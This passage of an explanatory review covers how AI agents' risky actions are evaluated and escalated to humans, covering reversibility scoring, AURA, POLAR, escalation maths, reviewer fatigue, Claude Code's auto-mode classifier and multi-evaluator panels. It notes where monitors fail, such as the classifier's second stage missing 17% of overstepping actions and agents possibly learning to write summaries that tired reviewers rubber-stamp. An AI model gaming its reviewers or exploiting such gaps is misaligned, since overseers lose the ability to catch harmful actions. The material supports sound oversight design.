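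A statistical correction fitted to past results can also bring estimates into line with success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it did so better than the bug-finding prompt. But the reviewer could hardly distinguish good solutions from bad ones, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction fixes the average estimate but doesn't help the reviewer tell solutions apart. An evaluator that gave every backup a 2% chance of being needed could likewise be right on average without helping to choose which ones to keep.

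A company would struggle to check the 2% figure against its own experience, because even if the figure were exactly right, there would be a 13% chance of no incidents in 100 similar deletions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that good estimates for single steps can still give a wrong estimate for the whole sequence. For example, if 20 steps each have a 99% chance of working and fail independently, the chance that all of them work is only 82%. If failures tend to occur together, the figure will be different, and nobody can calculate it from the separate estimates alone.

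### Estimates of harm

The evidence on how well models estimate harm is mixed and comes mostly from cybersecurity. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models gave systematically lower risk ratings than human participants did, although the two sets of ratings were correlated. An evaluator with this bias might rank actions correctly by risk but approve too many of them under a fixed risk limit.

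Other studies found closer agreement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examined a scenario in which criminals use AI for ransomware attacks on small businesses. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but the models were less consistent than the experts about how uncertain they were. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also found good agreement on probabilities, but not on quantities such as the number of attackers or how often each would try. A risk evaluator needs both kinds of estimate, because an error in the size of a loss distorts the result as much as an error in its probability. If the lost backup would cost $400,000 rather than $200,000, deletion breaks even at a probability of 1.5%.

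All three studies compared the models' answers with people's opinions, not with what later happened. Agreement with experts is useful if the alternative is to ask those experts, but it does not show that the models or the experts are right.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

The probability of rare harms is hard to estimate, so it helps to consider facts that do not depend on it, such as whether an action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tool calls into five classes of reversibility, from R0 to R4. An R0 call only reads data. The effects of an R1 call can be reversed exactly, while undoing an R2 call leaves a limited difference that the user accepts. R4 includes disclosure to outsiders, which cannot be undone, and any call that the system does not recognise.

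An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting the only copy of a backup fails the first requirement, while moving a verified copy can meet all three. The means of recovery must also survive the action, and the backups at PocketOS did not.

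The estimates can account for reversibility directly. Suppose the storage provider keeps deleted files for 30 days, and half of all requests for old backups would come within that time. The chance of a permanent loss then falls from 2% to 1%. The expected value of deletion rises to $4,000, and the average of its worst 5% of outcomes is −$34,000, which is within the limit. Cheap storage is still better, but the risk evaluator no longer has to block the deletion.

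Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Undoing the action can also cause new damage. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased a colleague's later edits.

Assigning the classes takes judgement as well. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft list and 67 were higher. Many of the differences depended on assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could repair it. Neither set of ratings is reliable enough to check the other against, so a company should check the classes of its most destructive tools itself.

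### AURA and what a weighted sum can hide

Some systems avoid estimating outcomes and score an action's features instead. In *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a language model scores the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. It does this for each relevant context, such as an untrusted website, and takes a weighted average across contexts. The overall score, called gamma, is then

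γ = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where each s is the score on one dimension and each u is that dimension's weight. In a sample set of thresholds, the system approves actions below 30, applies safeguards from 30 to 60, and sends anything higher to a person.

Satta Chiris and Mishra give the example of a web agent that is about to submit someone's personal data on a sign-up form. The action scores 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility, and 58 overall. The agent therefore pauses until the user has confirmed which email address to use and, if necessary, verified their identity. The paper does not measure whether the scores predict harm.

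A weighted sum lets low risk scores offset a high one. Suppose the backup deletion has a risk score of 1.0 on reversibility because nobody can undo it, and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, with all five weighted equally. Its overall score is 28 out of 100, so the system approves it. Adding five more equally weighted dimensions with scores of 0.1 would lower the total to 19, although the deletion would be no safer.

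The choice of weights can make this worse. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possibility, giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry dimensions and 10% to risks specific to the action. Under that split, a danger that appears only among the specific risks could add at most 10 points, which is not enough to move the action out of the lowest band.

AURA partly remedies this by also calculating the variance of the scores. A low total with a high variance is a sign that one or two dimensions account for most of the risk, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing those dimensions. In the backup example, the variance is 0.13 with five dimensions, which should attract attention, but only 0.07 with ten. Adding the extra dimensions therefore weakens the warning as well as lowering the score, and the paper gives no threshold for a review. A simple fix would be to set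 a separate limit for each serious dimension, which no other score could offset.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action. It scores the whole sequence by its weakest step instead of adding scores together. If any part is irreversible, the score is zero and the system blocks the action. This would stop the backup deletion, but it would also stop the agent from deleting a worthless temporary file, because the score does not include the size of the loss.

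Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, but the strongest model's score at the retailer fell from 0.383 to 0.173. Customers sometimes request actions that cannot be undone, and checking only for reversibility does not distinguish those requests from mistakes. The task scores do not measure how much harm the system prevented, so they cannot show whether that benefit outweighed the lost performance.

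### Rules and consequences in one agent

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) examined how rules and estimates of benefit affect each other. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid with five victims and several hazard zones. The user assigned one victim to the agent, and each victim had a deadline. Entering a hazard zone broke a rule. They tested five agent designs on the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with hazards that slowed the vehicle and once with hazards that did not.

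| Design | What the agent does | Assigned rescues completed, slow hazards | Assigned rescues completed, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Heads for the assigned victim and ignores the rule | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up nearby victims if this raises a utility score | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | Heads for the assigned victim but avoids hazards | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Avoids hazards and picks up nearby victims if this raises the score | Low | 0.507 |
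| Dutiful | Does the same, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The rule-following deontic agent completed more of its assigned rescues than the amoral one, 0.813 against 0.726, only because the rule steered it away from hazards that would have slowed it down. Each step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one. Route planning did not account for this delay, so the amoral agent's shorter routes were often slower, and it missed deadlines. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, and following the rule reduced the rate to 0.811.

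The utilitarian-deontic agent, which combines the rule with the utility score, never broke the rule but completed only 50.7% of its assigned rescues when hazards caused no delay. The utility formula accounts for much of this. It gives 100 points for a rescued victim and 50 for one on board, and subtracts 100 for a death, with small deductions for time and hazards. It gives the assigned victim no extra weight. The agent also compares its present situation only with the moment after the next pick-up, so it ignores any death that the detour causes later.

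The dutiful agent restored the rate to 0.811 by checking that each detour left enough time for the assigned rescue. It also saved more people overall, averaging 1.540 against the utilitarian-deontic agent's 1.361. This check may not explain all of the difference between the agents, because Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also limited the dutiful agent to one extra rescue per mission.

A single agent applies all of these standpoints to revise its own plan, so the experiment does not test separate evaluators. But separation alone would not correct a faulty utility formula. A separate value evaluator that counted this month's storage bill but not next year's audit would still favour deleting the backups.

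## Deciding when to escalate to a human

Someone at the company might know better than the evaluators how likely it is that the deleted backups will be needed. The legal department, for example, may have heard of a lawsuit that isn't in any file. Escalating the deletion would bring in that knowledge, but it takes someone's time, and human reviewers sometimes approve bad actions and refuse good ones.

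### The escalation rule

Suppose an action has a probability p of going badly. It gains G if it goes well and loses L if it goes badly. A review costs c, catches a share d of the bad actions and wrongly refuses a share f of the good ones. A refused action gains and loses nothing. The expected values are

Without review: (1 − p)G − pL

With review: (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − d)L − c

Review is worthwhile when the second is larger, which simplifies to

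pdL > c + (1 − p)fG

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the value lost to wrongful refusals.

For the backups, p is 2%, G is $6,000 and L is $194,000 (the $200,000 loss minus the saving). Suppose a review costs $50, catches 90% of bad deletions and refuses 5% of good ones. It prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $194,000 = $3,492, while wrongful refusals cost 0.98 × 0.05 × $6,000 = $294. After subtracting that and the $50 fee, the net gain is $3,148, which raises the expected value of deletion from $2,000 to $5,148.

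That is slightly better than the $5,000 from moving the backups to cheap storage. Review also reduces the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from $74,000 to $7,800, well within the company's $50,000 limit. If the agent responded to a refusal by moving the backups instead of leaving them in place, the expected value would rise to $5,483.

With these figures, review is better than deleting without review whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above 0.2%, so the evaluator does not need a precise estimate of that chance. Review is rarely worthwhile when the possible loss is small. If an action could cost at most $500, the chance of a bad outcome would have to exceed 11% to justify a $50 review, even if the reviewer never refused a good action.

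### When reviewers are overloaded

The 90% catch rate is the most doubtful number in the example. In the study where paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic found that the rate fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The table applies these rates to the backups and keeps the other figures the same.

| Bad deletions caught | Expected value of deletion | Average of the worst 5% |
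|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5,148 | −$7,800 |
| 50% | $3,596 | −$38,900 |
| 17% | $2,316 | −$64,500 |
| 5% | $1,850 | −$73,800 |
| No review | $2,000 | −$74,000 |

Cheap storage becomes the better choice once reviewers catch fewer than 86% of bad deletions. Below about 36%, reviewed deletion breaks the $50,000 limit, and below about 9%, review is worse than no review. Tired reviewers probably refuse fewer good actions too. If they caught 5% of bad deletions and refused only 1% of good ones, the expected value would be $2,085, so review would barely pay for itself. The testers were not working on their own projects, and staff who are affected by the result may be more careful.

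The escalation rule treats each case separately, but reviewers have limited attention. If one extra trivial case lowers the catch rate on 20 deletions like this one from 90% to 89.9%, it adds $78 in expected loss, more than the $50 cost of the review. The cost of a review should therefore include its effect on the other cases in the queue.

### Uncertainty, severity and disagreement

An evaluator often lacks the numbers that the rule needs, so most systems use simpler triggers.

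| Trigger | When it would escalate the deletion | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The evaluator cannot tell what a backup contains | It allows actions about which the evaluator is confidently wrong |
| Severity | The deletion would destroy the only copy | It escalates the deletion of unique files that everyone agrees are worthless |
| Disagreement | Two evaluators differ on whether a backup holds financial records | It allows actions when all the evaluators make the same mistake |

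Escalation rules work better when they combine uncertainty with severity, because the expected loss depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. For example, a small doubt might justify a review if it concerns the only copy of the company's accounts, but doubt about a worthless file does not.

Disagreement between evaluators is most informative when they are answering the same question. If the value evaluator favours deletion and the risk evaluator blocks it, each may be right about its own question, and a person may have nothing to correct.

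None of the three triggers depends on whether a person can help. If nobody at the company knows what an old backup contains, asking someone to approve its deletion achieves little. It would be more useful to ask them to open it and look.

### Measuring uncertainty by repeated sampling

*Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) describes a system that measures uncertainty by asking an agent the same question several times. The system checks a chatbot's replies to messages about self-harm. A worker agent labels each reply safe, unsafe or uncertain, and the reply passes if most of the answers are "safe". Otherwise, a triage agent sends it to a risk agent or a legal agent, and cases that remain unclear go to a person. The routes form a fixed graph without loops, so every case reaches a final label or a person within a few steps.

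They compared this system with a single agent on 112 replies, 44 of them unsafe. All the agents ran on GPT-5. The figures are averages over five runs.

| | Single agent | Graph, 1 sample | Graph, 3 samples | Graph, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Misses | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
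| Time in seconds | 17.7 | 12.3 | 42.1 | 83.6 |

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from escalating fewer cases, and cases sent to a person earn no credit in the score. With one sample, the number of wrong labels fell only from 15.0 to 12.2. Repeated sampling cannot explain the best result, which used a single sample and so had no measure of uncertainty. The main effects of repeated sampling were to send more cases to people and to take longer.

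The differences in misses are within the margin of error. If they are real, the one-sample version needed 17 fewer reviews but had 0.8 more misses. At $50 a review, that saves $850, which is not worth the extra misses if a miss means that a suicidal person receives a harmful reply.

Nearly all the misses with three or five samples came from split votes. Joshi and Rudow report that with five samples, an escalation threshold of 0.4 would have removed the misses. That threshold comes from the same cases, so it needs testing on new ones. Sampling also measures only consistency, so if a model misreads a backup's label the same way every time, five samples will agree on the wrong answer.

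### Escalating through tiers in healthcare

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, modelled their system on the way a nurse refers a case to a physician and then to a specialist. One agent chooses the kinds of expertise that a case needs, and another assigns the experts to three tiers, with up to three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Each expert returns:

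- a risk level, from low to critical
- its confidence in that assessment, from 0 to 1
- its reasoning
- a recommendation on whether to escalate

If any agent recommends escalation, the case moves up a tier, unless the next tier declines it and returns it with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, on four of the five benchmarks. Higher scores are better.

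| Benchmark | Single model | Best rival method | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Health questions from SafetyBench | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Triage decisions that follow a given ethical priority | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| Resistance to attacks that use images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The leads on SafetyBench and the image attacks are smaller than the margins of error. On a separate safety benchmark, removing the first tier hurt performance the most. Using the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it worked almost as well as using the strongest everywhere. These results make sense because a case that the first tier fails to flag never reaches the higher tiers.

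The most useful finding for choosing a trigger is that agents tended to be more confident when they asked for a human. When agents asked for a human despite being more than 90% confident, they had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. The confidence score measures how sure an agent is of its risk rating, so an agent can be 95% confident that a case is dangerous. A system that escalated only when confidence was low would have failed to send many of these cases to a human. Likewise, the evaluator for the backups might be certain that nobody can undo the deletion, which is a reason to ask a human.

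This pattern does not show that the system escalated the right cases, although Kim and colleagues take it as a sign of sophisticated judgement. They asked six doctors to rate the system's handling of 20 triage cases and measured how well the doctors agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was moderate on whether human oversight was necessary (0.61), weak on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26) and absent on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). Feedback from doctors raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, which is encouraging but would be a gain of only four cases out of 20.

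### An agent that decides when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that chooses when to involve a person. At each step, the agent either acts ("play") or asks, and the person simultaneously chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action runs.

Their main theorem assumes that this is a Markov potential game, a game of many steps in which one shared function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. If either player changes strategy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that

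Agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's strategy

Person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's strategy

The theorem also assumes that the person's extra term does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, which means the person gains nothing merely from being asked. If the agent switches from asking to acting at one step, the person's strategy does not change, so the agent's extra term stays the same. If the agent is also no worse off, Φ cannot have fallen. The person's extra term has not fallen either, so under these assumptions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the person.

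Giving both players the same reward is the easiest way to meet the assumptions, but it makes the conclusion obvious. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of strategies exists, some safe pair minimises the oversight penalty. Neither player can then reduce that penalty by changing only their own strategy without making the pair unsafe.

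The guarantee weakens quickly when interests differ. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the person could lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, that is 400 times κ. A backup agent rewarded only for saving storage is much further from the theorem's assumptions. It gets credit for $6,000 by acting, while the company bears the $200,000 loss. The theorem does not protect the company, and the rules of the game give the company no way to stop an agent that never asks. The result is best read as advice to designers to include the harm an agent could cause in its reward.

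In a simulated grid, Overman and Bayati added lava to the routes an agent had learned. The overseer knew only how to avoid the lava, and corrected the agent with random safe moves. After training, the agent reached its goal without entering the lava, and the agent and overseer each intervened on about 28% of steps. A second experiment used 144 scenarios with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent and overseer learned to coordinate on risky steps, but a language model played the human overseer, and oversight always led to a safe step, whereas real reviewers are less reliable.

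### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents damages people's ability to oversee them. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can follow, so approving them becomes a habit. People also practise the underlying work less and lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

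Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is good, and Anthropic's falling catch rate is a clear example. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is more indirect, since much of it comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The feedback loop through training is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

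One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. Still, experienced users do seem to be changing how they oversee agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research, write that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. The interruptions alone do not show how many mistakes the users catch.

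#### Asking at chosen decision points

Bengio and colleagues accept that people cannot approve every action in a long task. They recommend that a human decide at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's governance framework for agents lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. As an agent proves reliable, its operator can relax the requirements.

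Figures from Anthropic give this approach some support. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may read plans more carefully, although plans also give them more to disagree with. Instead of asking for approval of each delete command, the backup agent could present one plan that lists every backup, its contents and the cost of moving it.

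#### Measuring what reviewers catch

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice them. If reviewers miss too many, the company can give them a break, rotate them or retrain them. Anthropic's study used the same idea, replacing one ordinary prompt in each session with a dangerous command that never ran.

Planting errors gives an estimate of the catch rate used in the escalation rule, but the estimate is rough if only a few errors are planted. If a reviewer caught 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. In the backup example, cheap storage is the better choice at some rates in that range. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, which is difficult for rare harms because a company has few examples to copy.

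Companies can also watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to improve their measured results. For example, a reviewer who knows the company times each review could wait before clicking "approve".

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode addresses reviewer overload differently, by replacing many approval requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March, and the company began making it the default on several plans in August.

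Most actions never reach Anthropic's classifier because Claude Code automatically allows edits to files inside the project and tools that only read or search. The classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second re-evaluates any action the first flags, using step-by-step reasoning.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overstepping actions missed |
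|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but also allowed some harmful actions that the first had stopped. Escalating to a more thorough reviewer can therefore let more harmful actions through, and the same could happen with a human reviewer.

When the classifier blocks an action, it usually gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without asking the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. Deleting the backups could match a default rule against mass deletion of cloud storage, and the agent could respond by moving them instead. A person would have to review the deletion only if the agent kept trying.

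The study of paid testers also shows that people who approve commands without paying attention add little to the classifier. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. A company would do better to have people review only a few serious decisions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

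### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
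- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a system that seeks human approval only at chosen points could comply. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

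These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate.

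The backup agent would probably fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but does not list coding and infrastructure agents as high-risk by default. The $200,000 loss would still give the company a reason to decide who reviews the deletion.

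## Assigning roles so that evaluators do not share mistakes

Suppose a backup labelled "test data" contains customer invoices. If the evaluators for constraints, value and risk all rely on the label, they will all approve deleting the backup, and so would a fourth evaluator that relied on the same label.

Error correlation measures the extent to which evaluators are wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if one evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same cases. Designers have to keep this correlation low for extra evaluators to be worth adding.

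### What can differ between evaluators

| What differs | Example for the backups | Mistake that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One evaluator looks for reasons to delete, another for reasons to keep | Both misread a file in the same way |
| Model | The evaluators run on models from different companies | The models learned the same misconception |
| Information | One reads the backup catalogue, another the legal department's list of open cases | Both sources omit the same fact |
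| Tools | One can open a backup and look inside | The tool reads only part of the file |
| Authority | One can block the deletion but cannot carry it out | The evaluator blocks or allows the wrong action |

Instructions are the easiest of these to change, but the effect of changing them is easy to overestimate. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does not count agents as separate checks if they have different persona names but all repeat the same overall scoring task. The survey also found that the same role name can mean a persona prompt, a fixed workflow, ordinary code or a component with its own tools. Adversarial roles, such as a critic, were mostly persona prompts.

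Dividing the question among evaluators separates their roles further. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) describes a system that gives each verifier a different aspect of an answer to check, then adds up their approvals without any discussion between them. Using separate evaluators for rules, value and risk follows the same principle.

Restricting what an evaluator can do helps contain its mistakes, though it does not make the evaluator more accurate. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that improves the prompts of other AI agents, mostly ones that review contracts. One agent diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text. Another drafts a change but cannot apply it, and a third grades the draft. Only a coordinating agent has tools, and it applies a change only if both the grader and a set of fixed checks in code accept it. The three agents without tools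 never see the test cases that the coordinator holds back.

The grader's approval should not be final. In about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of which the grader had approved. Those six lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests exposed these mistakes, which nobody could have found by rereading the drafts.

### Fixed roles and roles activated by the action

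With fixed roles, every evaluator reads every action. The alternative is to call some evaluators only for the types of action they understand. Zhuo and Liu (2026) built such a panel in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* for a coding agent that explores and explains a codebase but cannot change it.

The panel has six judges. Two read every turn, one for overall progress and one for bias in the agent's reasoning. The other four cover navigation, note-taking, conclusions and errors, and each reads only the turns in its own area. The judges send ratings and short reasons to a "coach", which decides whether to let the turn pass, add a hint or reject an attempt to finish.

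Zhuo and Liu tested the panel in 24 runs with GPT-4.1, now an old model. With the panel, the agent took 2.5 times as many turns and visited 3.4 times as many files, but its conclusions became less well grounded in the code. Grounding scores, which other models assigned, had mostly been between 0.85 and 0.95, and the median fell to about 0.68. Late in the runs, the agent did less close reading of the code and repeatedly tried to finish, but the coach kept refusing.

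This is a poor result for the panel, but it is weak evidence about activated roles, because Zhuo and Liu did not test a version where all six judges read every turn. The judges also had plenty of opportunity to share mistakes, because all six and the coach ran on one model, DeepSeek-V3, and the judges read the agent's own reasoning.

The clearest advantage of activated roles is that they require fewer checks. Suppose the backup agent takes 200 actions, of which 10 are destructive. Six evaluators would make 1,200 checks if they all read every action, but only 440 if four of them read just the destructive ones.

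The drawback is that an error in the rule for activating evaluators can make them all miss the same problem. If the rule classifies actions by command name, a "move" that copies a backup and then deletes the original would not activate any of the four evaluators for deletions. It is safer to classify actions by their effect on the files, and to call every evaluator when the type is unknown. Checks that run as ordinary code take so little compute that they can stay on for every action.

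### Examiner, advocate, challenger and adjudicator

Wahi also proposes splitting the work of a single judge into opposed roles, because a single judge was too lenient when it scored software from 1 to 5. It gave a robustness score of 4 to a program that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash, while a human expert gave the program 1. It also gave 4 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

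According to Wahi, such a judge gathers the facts, argues both sides and decides in a single pass, so the favourable reading wins without a contest. The proposed design gives each job to a separate role:

| Role | Task | Applied to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Lists the facts and may not score them | Lists each backup's age, contents and number of copies |
| Advocate | Argues for the highest score that the facts support | Cites the $6,000 saving and the lack of recent requests |
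| Challenger | Looks for serious defects, each of which sets a maximum score | Finds that one backup is the only copy |
| Adjudicator | Checks the challenger's findings against the facts, gives reasons and then decides | Confirms that no other copy exists, applies the maximum and refuses |

The maximum scores are the most promising part. The challenger only has to show that a defect exists. A rule written in advance determines how much the defect matters, so a persuasive advocate cannot talk the adjudicator into ignoring it.

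Wahi has not tested the four roles, and the evidence behind them is thin. Four attempts to correct the judge by rewriting its instructions failed, and its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%, which Wahi takes as a sign that structural changes work better than rewording. But the test had only 54 codebases, so the revised judge matched the reference score on only three more codebases than the original judge did. A model that Wahi's team had tuned to match human scores supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

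The design also leaves one way for all the roles to fail together. The advocate, challenger and adjudicator work from the examiner's list, so if the examiner copies the wrong label, their debate concerns the wrong facts. You et al. call this risk "upstream lock-in". Letting the challenger open the backups itself would reduce it.

### A team of rivals

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for financial analysis that gives agents conflicting goals instead of opposite sides of an argument. A planner aims for completeness, an executor for a practical solution, and critics for correctness. The planner writes the acceptance criteria before the work begins, and the user approves the plan. Each critic can veto work in its own area, such as code or charts. If a critic vetoes something, the team tries again. The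 critics run on models from a different provider than the agents whose work they check.

Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed the critics on the first attempt and 351 passed after retries. Users rejected the results of the other 41, or 7.9%. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues count every session in which a critic intervened as containing an error, which gives an initial error rate of 75%. Some of those interventions may have been false alarms, but the researchers did not measure how many.

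They also calculate that 7.8% of sessions should end in rejection if the layers of critics fail independently, which matches the observed figure. But they took each layer's failure rate from the same sessions, so the product of these rates would match whether or not the failures were independent. The critics for code and charts never disagreed, because they reviewed different outputs. This division of labour is sensible, but it does not show that their errors are uncorrelated.

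The only direct comparison used one task, finding a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and an expense report. A single agent succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the team in 18 of 20. With so few trials, the gap could be due to chance. The team also had different models, automatic retries and a separate program for running code, so nobody can tell how much the opposed roles contributed.

A smaller test gives some support for using separate reviewers. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify an answer it had got right, it switched to a wrong answer in three of five trials.

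In many of the 41 rejected sessions, the critics lacked a fact that was not in the record, such as what the user had meant. No choice of goals or models for the critics would have supplied it.

### Three roles on one model

The closest study of evaluators that differ only in their instructions is *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026). Three agents, all running GPT-5.5 Chat, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. They judged independently in the first round, then read each other's arguments and could change their verdicts in the second. Fixed rules combined the verdicts, and two matching verdicts settled a case before the skeptic could use its veto.

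Ji ran the panel on 1,950 examples from six benchmarks, in all six possible speaking orders, and compared it with a single judge:

| Benchmark | Single judge | Panel | Difference in points | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia facts with subtle edits) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | Yes |
| Composed (four claims that must all hold) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | Yes |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | No |
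| HaluEval (invented answers to questions) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | No |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims and their sources) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | No |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | Yes |

The comparison is seriously flawed, as Ji acknowledges, because the single judge ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the differences combine the effects of the panel and the model. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel's advantage fell from +8.5 to −1.3 points on VitaminC and from +2.0 to −2.3 on RAGTruth. The table therefore cannot show whether three roles are better or worse than one. The gain on Composed means little in any case, because both systems rejected almost every claim and scored at about chance level.

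The results from inside the panel are more useful, since they do not depend on the single judge. The second round added little. Ji measured how far each second-round argument was from everything in the first round, on a scale where 0 means no new content, and the median was 0.068. This measure can miss a short but decisive point, such as one corrected number. Agents also mostly kept their original confidence, and verdicts with a confidence of 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time.

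However, the discussion did have some value. On WiCE, agents that could read the full debate history reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% when it was hidden. Ji did not repeat this test on the other benchmarks.

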